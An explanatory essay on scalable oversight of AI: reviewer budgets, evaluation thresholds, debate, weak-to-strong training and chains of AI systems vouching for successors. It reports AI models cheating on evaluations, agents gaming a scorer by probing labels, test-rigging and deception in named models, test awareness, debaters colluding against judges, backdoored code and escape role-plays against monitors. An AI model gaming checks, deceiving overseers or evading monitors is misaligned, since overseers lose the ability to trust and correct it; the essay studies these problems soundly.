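The budget may cause trouble first, as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He accepts that an AI system could do things too subtle for any human to understand, but he thinks it is more important to prepare for systems that do a huge number of things, each of which a person could understand after a long investigation. The developer would have the budget to investigate any one of them but not all of them.

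Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that the developer would miss even after spending the whole project's budget on checking it. But no developer will spend that much on one action, and he finds it very plausible that some dangerous actions will be too subtle to catch with the budget reviewers actually have.

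Suppose a company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week and a person needs four hours to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 40,000 hours, or 1,000 people working 40 hours a week. The company might check a random 1% instead, which would take ten people.

If one output in 1,000 contains a serious failure, there will be about ten bad outputs that week. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

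1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If the reviewers recognise only half of the failures they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 5%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one failure in the sample, the company would need to check about 26% of the outputs, which would take 260 reviewers.

Random checks would work better over a longer period. After 30 weeks, the same ten reviewers would have about a 95% chance of having checked at least one bad output. But by then the system would have produced about 300 of them, and nearly all would have gone into use unchecked. That might be acceptable for minor bugs, because the company could investigate the first one it found and look for others like it, but not if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

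A correct review can also be a problem if it comes late. Shlegeris points out that AI agents may have to sit idle waiting for approval, and that some kinds of training work worse when ratings arrive late. A company with enough reviewers to check everything eventually could still be under pressure to skip reviews.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of work to review is already a problem. Bodkin and colleagues argue that it could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He may still understand the code when he looks at it, but that doesn't help him oversee code he never reads.

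The limit could also become less severe in training. Shlegeris suggests that more capable models might learn from fewer ratings, which would let developers spend more on each one. For example, if a future model needed only 1,000 ratings instead of 50,000, raters could examine each answer for 200 minutes instead of four in the same total time.

Shlegeris suggests measuring how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it. This would help show whether reviewers lack time or knowledge. Suppose that after four hours, two groups have each caught 30% of the flaws planted in a program. If after 40 hours the first group has caught 90% and the second still only 30%, the first mainly needed more time, while the second probably needed knowledge or tools it didn't have.

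His argument is convincing for models close to human ability, especially on work like programming, where people can investigate a suspicious result. It is weaker for questions that experts couldn't settle in any amount of time, such as whether good behaviour in tests will continue in a much more capable model. Money also can't always make up for a shortage of time, because a company may not be able to find 1,000 people with the right expertise.

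If Shlegeris is right, the first evaluation threshold a company crosses may depend as much on its staffing as on its AI. The threshold would then be easier to move, but it would not correspond to any fixed level of AI progress, since two companies with the same model could be on opposite sides of it.

### Would anyone notice the crossing?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows how well a capability threshold can work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

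Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

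If a model breaks into a secure system, that proves it can. Failing to break in proves much less, because the testers might have given it poor instructions or tools, or the model might not have tried. OpenAI sensibly tightened security while it was still unsure. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google also couldn't rule out that its newest model had reached several capability thresholds.

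Other capability thresholds are much harder to locate. METR got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete, because the model cheated so often.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
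| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It had already warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the test was becoming less able to measure models as they improved.

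METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was reasonable, but METR had to weigh several pieces of evidence rather than rely on a single measurement. The estimates also show that a capability test can depend on people's ability to evaluate the model's work, since METR had to recognise the cheating first.

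Anthropic had even more trouble dating its threshold for AI research. In its August risk report, the company said that the pace of progress had not doubled, though SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident about this than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

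METR's own later estimate was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range is too wide to settle whether progress had doubled, and METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the exact amount was hard to quantify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

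Zinner describes how Anthropic's account changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

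Anthropic's decision to act on a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say Anthropic made them remove most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

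An evaluation threshold has an advantage before anyone crosses it because researchers can approach it using harmless tasks, such as finding planted flaws in an accounting program. They don't need to give a model a dangerous ability or let it attack anything, whereas capability tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI says that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

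Researchers can also study reviewers directly by giving them more time, asking them to explain their decisions, or bringing in a colleague with different expertise, and seeing what changes. Testing models is complicated by the possibility that a system behaves differently because it recognises the test. Mowshowitz reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was much more aware of being tested than its predecessors. People also behave differently when they know they are being tested, usually by paying more attention, so a company would need to plant some flaws in ordinary work without warning its reviewers.

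After the crossing, the capability threshold becomes the easier of the two to locate. A model that gains an ability may reveal it by doing something new. When reviewers lose the ability to judge its work, they approve more bad outputs, and those approvals look the same as approvals of good ones.

An evaluation threshold is easier to notice than a capability threshold only if a company looks for it in advance, on tasks for which someone still has reliable answers. Much of programming and mathematics meets that condition, but the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks where the danger may be greatest do not, because researchers may not know which answers are right or which flaws to plant. Without regular testing, people are more likely to notice that a model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack than that they can no longer judge its research.

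Developers could use a capability threshold to judge when failures would become dangerous and an evaluation threshold to judge whether reviewers would catch them. Anthropic is already considering something similar. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says the company does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Its policy for the threshold includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. Whether these measures protect human control will depend partly on how much AI can help people check work they could not check alone.

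## How far can AI-assisted oversight move the point where checking fails?

With help from AI, reviewers might be able to judge work that would otherwise be beyond them. Most methods of scalable oversight replace a judgement that is too hard with easier ones. These methods succeed only if the judge (a person, or in many experiments a weaker model standing in for one) gets the easier judgements right and those judgements together lead to the right verdict on the whole.

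### Making a hard judgement easier

In the simplest method, one model critiques another model's work. Someone reviewing a 2,000-line program may not know where to look. If a model points to one line and explains that a negative number there would erase a customer's record, the reviewer has only a small claim to check. Critiques therefore help most with faults that people would recognise once they saw them, like the hidden tricks in the Underhanded C contest.

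AI critiques help less when the reviewer can't tell good objections from bad ones. If a model raises 40 objections and only 10 are right, a reviewer who accepts them all will reject a lot of sound code, and one who ignores them all gains nothing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that a critique can itself be hard to judge, and that a critique of the critique may then help. Further rounds of critique turn this into a debate.

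Amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, splits a hard question into smaller ones. Someone who cannot say whether a bridge design is safe might ask a model how much weight the bridge has to carry, how strong the steel is and how fast it will rust, and then combine the answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions.

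Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to ratings. People first train models to help them evaluate work, using tasks where they can tell whether the help is good. They then use those helpers to rate the work of a more capable model. For the bridge, one helper might check the engineer's arithmetic while another compares the design with bridges that have collapsed.

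Both methods need smaller questions that people can answer reliably. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the existing proposals assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. In safety research, experts would still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment on a model organism (a model researchers have deliberately given a known flaw) reveals about whether the next model is scheming. A mistake there could invalidate the whole safety assessment. Splitting the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

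### A debate about a story the judge has not read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly.

Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long, that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, so they could respond only to arguments from earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

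In an invented example, a spaceship's engine has failed, and the judge must decide whether the engineer, Mara, broke it deliberately or by accident. In the first round, the debater arguing for sabotage quotes a line in which Mara leaves her bunk at night carrying a wrench. The debater arguing for an accident quotes Mara saying that her hand slipped on a valve. The program verifies both quotations, and the judge leans towards an accident.

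In the second round, the sabotage debater quotes the sentence just before Mara's explanation, which says she had practised the lie all morning. The accident debater, who has not yet seen this quotation, argues that engineers often carry wrenches. In the third round, the accident debater replies that Mara was lying about something else, but supports this with a quotation that the program cannot find in the story. The judge ignores that quotation and chooses sabotage.

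The judge only had to understand how one sentence changed the meaning of another, and could do that without knowing the whole story. But the debater arguing for sabotage had to find that sentence. If it had relied on the wrench, the judge would probably have chosen the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

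They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the adviser, argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser defending the accident would have quoted only the remark about the valve, and the judge would have had to think to ask what came before it. Judges' most common mistake in consultancy was failing to draw out key quotations like this.

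| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Could read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The table gives the share of questions each kind of judge got right. The 89% comes from earlier work by other researchers on the same kind of question. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges, kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, and collected 953 verdicts from them in the main experiment. The human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

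People also had a fairly good sense of when to trust their own verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. This implies that they were right on only about three-quarters of the rest. A company could use judges' confidence to send doubtful cases to someone with more time.

Debate had not always worked this well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that early experiments with human debaters and short debates on the same kind of reading question did not make judges much more accurate. Later work succeeded with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. So a poor result may be due to weak debaters rather than a judge who could not benefit from debate.

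Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented an alternative story, and the judge would have had no way to detect it. Many real questions have nothing as easy to check as a quotation. A debate about physics might rely on experiments, but a stronger model might know things it can't easily prove.

### Does debate help a judge who lacks skill?

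The judges in that experiment lacked information but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. People supervising a stronger system might have all the facts and still not follow the reasoning, like the medieval lord in Wentworth's gunpowder example.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued each side, and models of different strengths judged.

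Debate beat consultancy on every set. Kenton and colleagues call this encouraging but say consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. The right-hand column below covers the five sets without images.

| Judge | Judge cannot read the article | Everyone sees the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Debate no better | Debate worse |
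| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges for the right-hand column because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They gained little or nothing from debate, and more rounds did not help. Judges that could read the article did best when they just read it.

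Debate might do better than it did in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies train models much more to answer questions directly than to judge debates, so judges with the right training could improve. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, either, and the theory behind debate predicts accurate verdicts only after such training. But debate clearly helped judges who lacked a document and barely helped those who lacked skill, who are more like people overseeing a system that reasons better than they do.

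Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. The adviser was about as likely to convince the judges when it was wrong as when it was right.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. On the sets where everyone saw the same text, the adviser chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be just as accurate but would detect none of its mistakes. When a second model argued against the adviser, judges noticed far more of its mistakes, although they also rejected more of its right answers. If developers trained the adviser on verdicts reached without an opposing model, they would reward its mistakes along with its right answers.

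### Could a more persuasive system mislead the judge?

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and picking the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate, because persuasive writing helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates, where both sides became more persuasive, judges became more accurate.

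This is good evidence that persuasiveness can help the judge when debaters face an opponent, at least when they can quote a text. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of questions and found a weaker effect. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, but on questions without an article, this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more persuasive.

Both studies rate debaters using Elo, a system designed for chess. If one debater's rating is D points higher than the other's, its chance of winning is:

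1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose arguing for the right answer is worth 100 points of skill. If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge will choose the right answer about 64% of the time. If the debater with the wrong answer is 200 points more skilled, that debater will have a net advantage of 100 points, and the judge will do worse than chance, choosing the right answer about 36% of the time.

Developers can avoid most of that imbalance by having two copies of the same model debate each other, but they would still have to make sure that the copies compete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The experiments may also have made debate look more effective than it is, because developers had trained the models to be honest, which could have made them worse at defending false answers. Evidence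 from 2024 models doesn't settle whether people could follow arguments between systems far more capable than themselves.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to point to the flaw in a false argument, which isn't always possible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a question into many parts and answers them so that only one answer is wrong and neither debater could find the error in any practical amount of time.

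The standard example is deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these million claims is false.

The honest debater can run a quick test and learn that the number is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, so it doesn't show which claim is false. In a simple debate, the honest debater has to pick one claim to attack, and a random choice has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. So the judge will almost certainly examine a true claim and find nothing wrong with it.

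For prime numbers, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject every argument with too many parts to check, because some of those arguments will be sound. Without a shortcut, the judge can't see the failure, even though the honest debater knows that the argument contains a mistake.

In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater is no longer at a disadvantage when a flaw is hard to find. One debater, the prover, still splits up the question, but the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being right instead of picking one to attack. If the estimator knows that one of a million claims is false but not which one, it can give each a 99.9999% chance of being true. The prover can gain only by showing that an estimate is wrong, and it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

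The mathematical argument relies on the false part being computationally indistinguishable from the others, which means that no practical calculation can pick it out. It answers a problem that looked serious for debate, but only under certain conditions. If a sound argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and an estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%, assuming the steps are independent. Small doubts about each step could therefore lead the method to reject a true conclusion. The method should work better when a conclusion does not depend on every step being certain.

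*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes research on debate as finding the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments. Even under those conditions, developers would still have to train real models to debate as well as the mathematics requires, and the judge would have to be right about the smallest parts of an argument.

### Can a weak teacher train a stronger student?

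In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model labels a set of examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The judge does not have to follow the stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model may already have learned a lot about the task in earlier training, so the labels might only have to indicate which task to do. The stronger model could then become more accurate than the weak one. Collin Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

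A student model is more likely to learn its teacher's consistent mistakes than its random ones, because consistent mistakes form a pattern. This is worrying for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's mistakes are systematic by definition.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far the student gets from the weak teacher's accuracy towards what it could have achieved with correct labels:

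PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 74%, and the same student trained on correct labels would reach 80%, the PGR is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Finding the ceiling and grading the student and teacher all require known answers, so nobody can calculate the score on tasks where people don't know the answers. Those are the tasks where people would most need weak-to-strong training. Researchers can only test the method on tasks with known answers and try to work out whether it would succeed on others.

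In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

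The agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they learned. One of their better ideas was to estimate how often the weak teacher was wrong on different kinds of example and correct its labels accordingly. Another was to train only on labels that fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples.

The score of 0.97 is weak evidence of a nearly complete solution. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so they could adapt their methods to the test. The researchers also tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming questions. The agents' best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not draw out enough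 of what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some submitted the same predictions twice with one label changed, and used the difference in scores to learn which label was right. On programming questions, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to block these tricks, but the agents found new ones.

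The experiment is strong evidence that AI agents can search quickly for better methods when they have a reliable score to aim for, but much weaker evidence that a weak supervisor can now train a frontier model well. People could still understand everything the agents proposed, and checking an idea took far less time than inventing it would have. The researchers expect that to change if developers reward agents only for their scores. They suggest training the agents to produce ideas that people can follow.

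### What happens as the gap widens?

Debate and weak-to-strong training may work when the overseer is only slightly weaker than the system it oversees, but fail when the overseer is much weaker. To study this, Engels and colleagues had models of different abilities play four games in which one model acted as an overseer and another tried to defeat it.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In the debate game, a judge has to choose the right answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful change in a program and another tries to spot it. In the Wargames role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides who succeeds.

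Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher, a gap at which people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
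| Wargames | 9.4% |

These are estimates for the best arrangement of oversight, including extra overseers of intermediate ability where they would help. The 51.7% for debate means the judge has learned almost nothing, since a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Debate's large lead over the other three games is therefore misleading, because random play would almost never succeed in those.

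The exact figures are uncertain because they extend trends beyond the models in the study. In a shorter account, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers list models with ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, but write that success quickly falls to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. In their full paper, success in debate instead levels off near 50%, which is no better than guessing for a judge choosing between two answers.

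Some details are more encouraging than the table. In the debate game, models with greater general ability were better judges but not noticeably better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape detection. Many of the faults would have been obvious to a person. However, real attacks could spread across several files, and Engels and colleagues told the models to behave badly, so the models may not have acted as one with harmful aims of its own would.

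The results suggest that oversight declines gradually, and that the same gap in ability can be manageable in one task and disastrous in another. A developer might therefore gain more from setting tasks that favour the overseer, such as requiring short programs with simple structures, than from finding a slightly better overseer.

### Why have hard fuzzy tasks been so difficult?

All these experiments used tasks with known answers or clear winners. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 and does not really know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that add reasoning could not improve the results. For example, people might judge the tone of a letter in a few seconds and be no more accurate after hearing two models debate it for an hour.

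If that guess is right, researchers can infer little from the disappointing results about tasks where reasoning matters, such as working out what an experiment implies about a future model. But they rarely have trustworthy labels for those tasks, so they can't easily test scalable oversight on them. The guess is some reason to keep trying, but not evidence that the methods will succeed.

Leike doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. He says researchers can already measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong generalisation, where they can use PGR. In other areas, they could write a marking guide, have models work towards it, and revise it whenever the models find a way to exploit it. Where models lack good research judgement, people could let them try many ideas, pick the most interesting results, and ask the models to repeat those experiments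 many times.

That seems a reasonable way to find methods that work. Repeating an experiment guards against lucky results, but it does not show whether people understand the result. A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that a model writing research code makes dozens of fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, which is too many for people to check.

Later work has made progress on failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that train a model to avoid one known fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to requests meant to bypass its safeguards. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the data used in comparable stages of some published training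 methods. The trained model came close to the released version's scores on the ten faults in the study.

This could save researchers a lot of time and make models safer. But according to the paper, the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole, because the agents reduced and measured only those ten faults.

### Does the threshold move or disappear?

AI assistance can move the evaluation threshold a long way when people lack time or information and the assistant can give them evidence they can check. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judging from a transcript of at most 900 words were almost as accurate as other people who had answered similar questions after reading the stories. An improvement like that would be valuable to a company with more work than its reviewers can read, even if the models were no more capable than the reviewers.

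The evidence is much weaker when people have all the information but cannot judge the reasoning. In these cases, critiques, debate and methods that split up a task make oversight depend on a different skill. For example, a judge who can't tell whether a research plan is safe may be able to tell whether one objection to it is sound. If so, checking fails only when the judge can no longer evaluate objections, but that point is no later than before if every useful objection is as hard to judge as the plan.

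Developers can partly measure how far AI assistance moves the point where checking fails. They could give judges debates about questions with known answers, have one debater defend a wrong answer, and record how often the judge accepts it. They could then repeat the test with more capable debaters and harder questions. To see whether the assistance helps, they would need to compare the results with those of judges working alone. They should also report the detection rate for wrong answers separately from overall accuracy, because a judge can score well just by agreeing with an assistant that is usually right.

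Weak-to-strong generalisation is different because it could work beyond the point where checking fails without moving that point. People would supervise only the work they could judge, and the stronger model would have to apply what it learned to work they couldn't. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers can't directly measure whether this has happened if they can't evaluate the harder work. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way to check it.

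## Can each generation of AI vouch for the next?

Debate and critiques still leave the final verdict to a person. Another hope is that people will only have to verify the first AI system in a chain, one about as capable as they are. That system would verify a slightly more capable successor, which would verify the next, and so on. The last system might be far beyond human understanding, but no overseer would have to judge something much more capable than itself.

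### A chain of small steps

Leike's *Alignment MVP* (2022) describes the system that would start the chain. An MVP, or "minimal viable product", is the simplest version of something that does its job, which here is to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. Leike argues that the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try more things at once. It would not have to be fully aligned either. It could do useful research without open internet access, and it would not need to tell people everything it knew.

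In 2023 OpenAI announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to attempt something like this. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), they hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher. That same year, Leike called aligning just the next generation "a substantially easier problem" (quoted in Buteau, *Lessons from Jan Leike*).

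People would still have to recognise good research. Leike expects checking work to be easier than doing it, and asks what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. But people picking the most promising of a million ideas would be doing best-of-n selection with their own judgement as a proxy for quality, so they would also favour bad ideas whose flaws they overlook.

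A related objection in the LessWrong discussion of Leike's essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that people may be better at judging proposals from humans trying to solve the problem than proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score. If so, Leike cannot assume that people who can recognise a good human proposal will also recognise a good AI one.

Eventually the AI systems would do work that people could not check at all. Defenders of the plan answer that other AI systems would be checking it by then. If superintelligent systems were building a shell of solar collectors around the sun, for example, no human could oversee the engineering, but slightly weaker systems could, and still weaker ones would have overseen those. The defenders deny that splitting one huge gap into many small ones merely hides it, because the labour available for oversight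 grows along with AI capability. A company that put a tenth of its AI labour into checking would have a hundred times as much checking once its AI systems did a hundred times as much work.

That is a good answer to a shortage of time, which Shlegeris expects to cause trouble first, but a weaker one to a shortage of understanding, because a hundred times as many checkers with the same blind spot will still miss the same error. The approach also depends on the system at the start of the chain. The defenders think a system that people could trust with year-long research tasks would probably be enough, and they treat whether anyone can build it as a separate question.

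In their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that starting point. They argue that an AI with only human ability could not solve the alignment problem, and that nobody could trust an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses until the problem was solved. The defenders reply that thousands of copies of a trustworthy researcher could together achieve more than any genius, and that copying the researcher gives it no obvious reason to want to take over.

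Critics answer that a system people can trust with a year of research sounds more like a solution to the alignment problem than a starting point, since current models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can automatically check whether a model has altered the tests in a programming task, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to a model will make it follow complicated instructions more faithfully. A year of useful research also requires general problem-solving ability, and a system with that ability might begin to reason about why it was pursuing the goals it had been given.

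Critics also question whether one generation could pass its alignment on to the next. If alignment is a single property, such as a settled motive to follow instructions, a system that has it might be able to reproduce it in a successor. But developers mostly seem to find misbehaviour one case at a time, which suggests that alignment is more like having learned to handle many separate cases. A model that has learned to stop chatbots from offending people would not necessarily know how to stop another model from designing harmful medicines. The critics suspect that defenders switch between these two views, using the second to explain how people would align the first system and the first to explain how that system would align its successors.

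Developers' ability to deal with new problems as they arise has been partly tested. *Alignment is not solved* reports that early models with heavy reinforcement learning behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged its tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive. The gains of 2025 followed, which gives the plan some support. But people could still judge those fixes, so the episode does not show that one AI system could judge fixes made to another.

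### How could an honest safety assessment be wrong?

Bowkis and colleagues model the plan as a company building a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent study how to align the next one, then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

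Because the new agent will also do research, the company's assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it. If nobody can, the chain of assessments breaks even if the new agent is honest.

The plan could fail because an agent deliberately sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which the agents are not scheming and the research appears to succeed, but everyone is confident in a safety assessment that is badly wrong.

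At first, the agents would run experiments, build tests and watch other models for bad behaviour, while people made most of the important judgements, including what the results meant. Later, the agents would invent new methods and measures and write more of the assessments, and people would review their work much as a funding body reviews what researchers did with a grant. The assessments might start out familiar and then drift towards concepts that no human had used before.

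Many of these judgements are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to interpret proxies such as honesty tests, choose which questions to study, and decide whether the research covers enough ground. A set of studies could contain no false statements and still leave out the danger that mattered.

Human researchers make errors in these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot. One is a selection effect, in which training for human approval leaves the errors that people miss.

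Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. The style of a test might also reveal that it is a test, even if a reviewer saw nothing wrong with it, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues.

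Copies of one agent also share their weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), their training process and much of their data, so they may make the same mistake in many studies that appear to confirm one another. Such mistakes would be harder to catch because an assessment might draw on far more studies than people could read, the connections between those studies might be complicated, and reviewers would be under pressure to work quickly.

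The last reason is that a solution for superhuman AI might rest on arguments people cannot follow. An agent could rely on concepts unlike any humans use, or on patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. This is the only one of the five reasons that would make an error impossible for any reviewer to find. All five are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much harder the errors are to find. They accept that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch.

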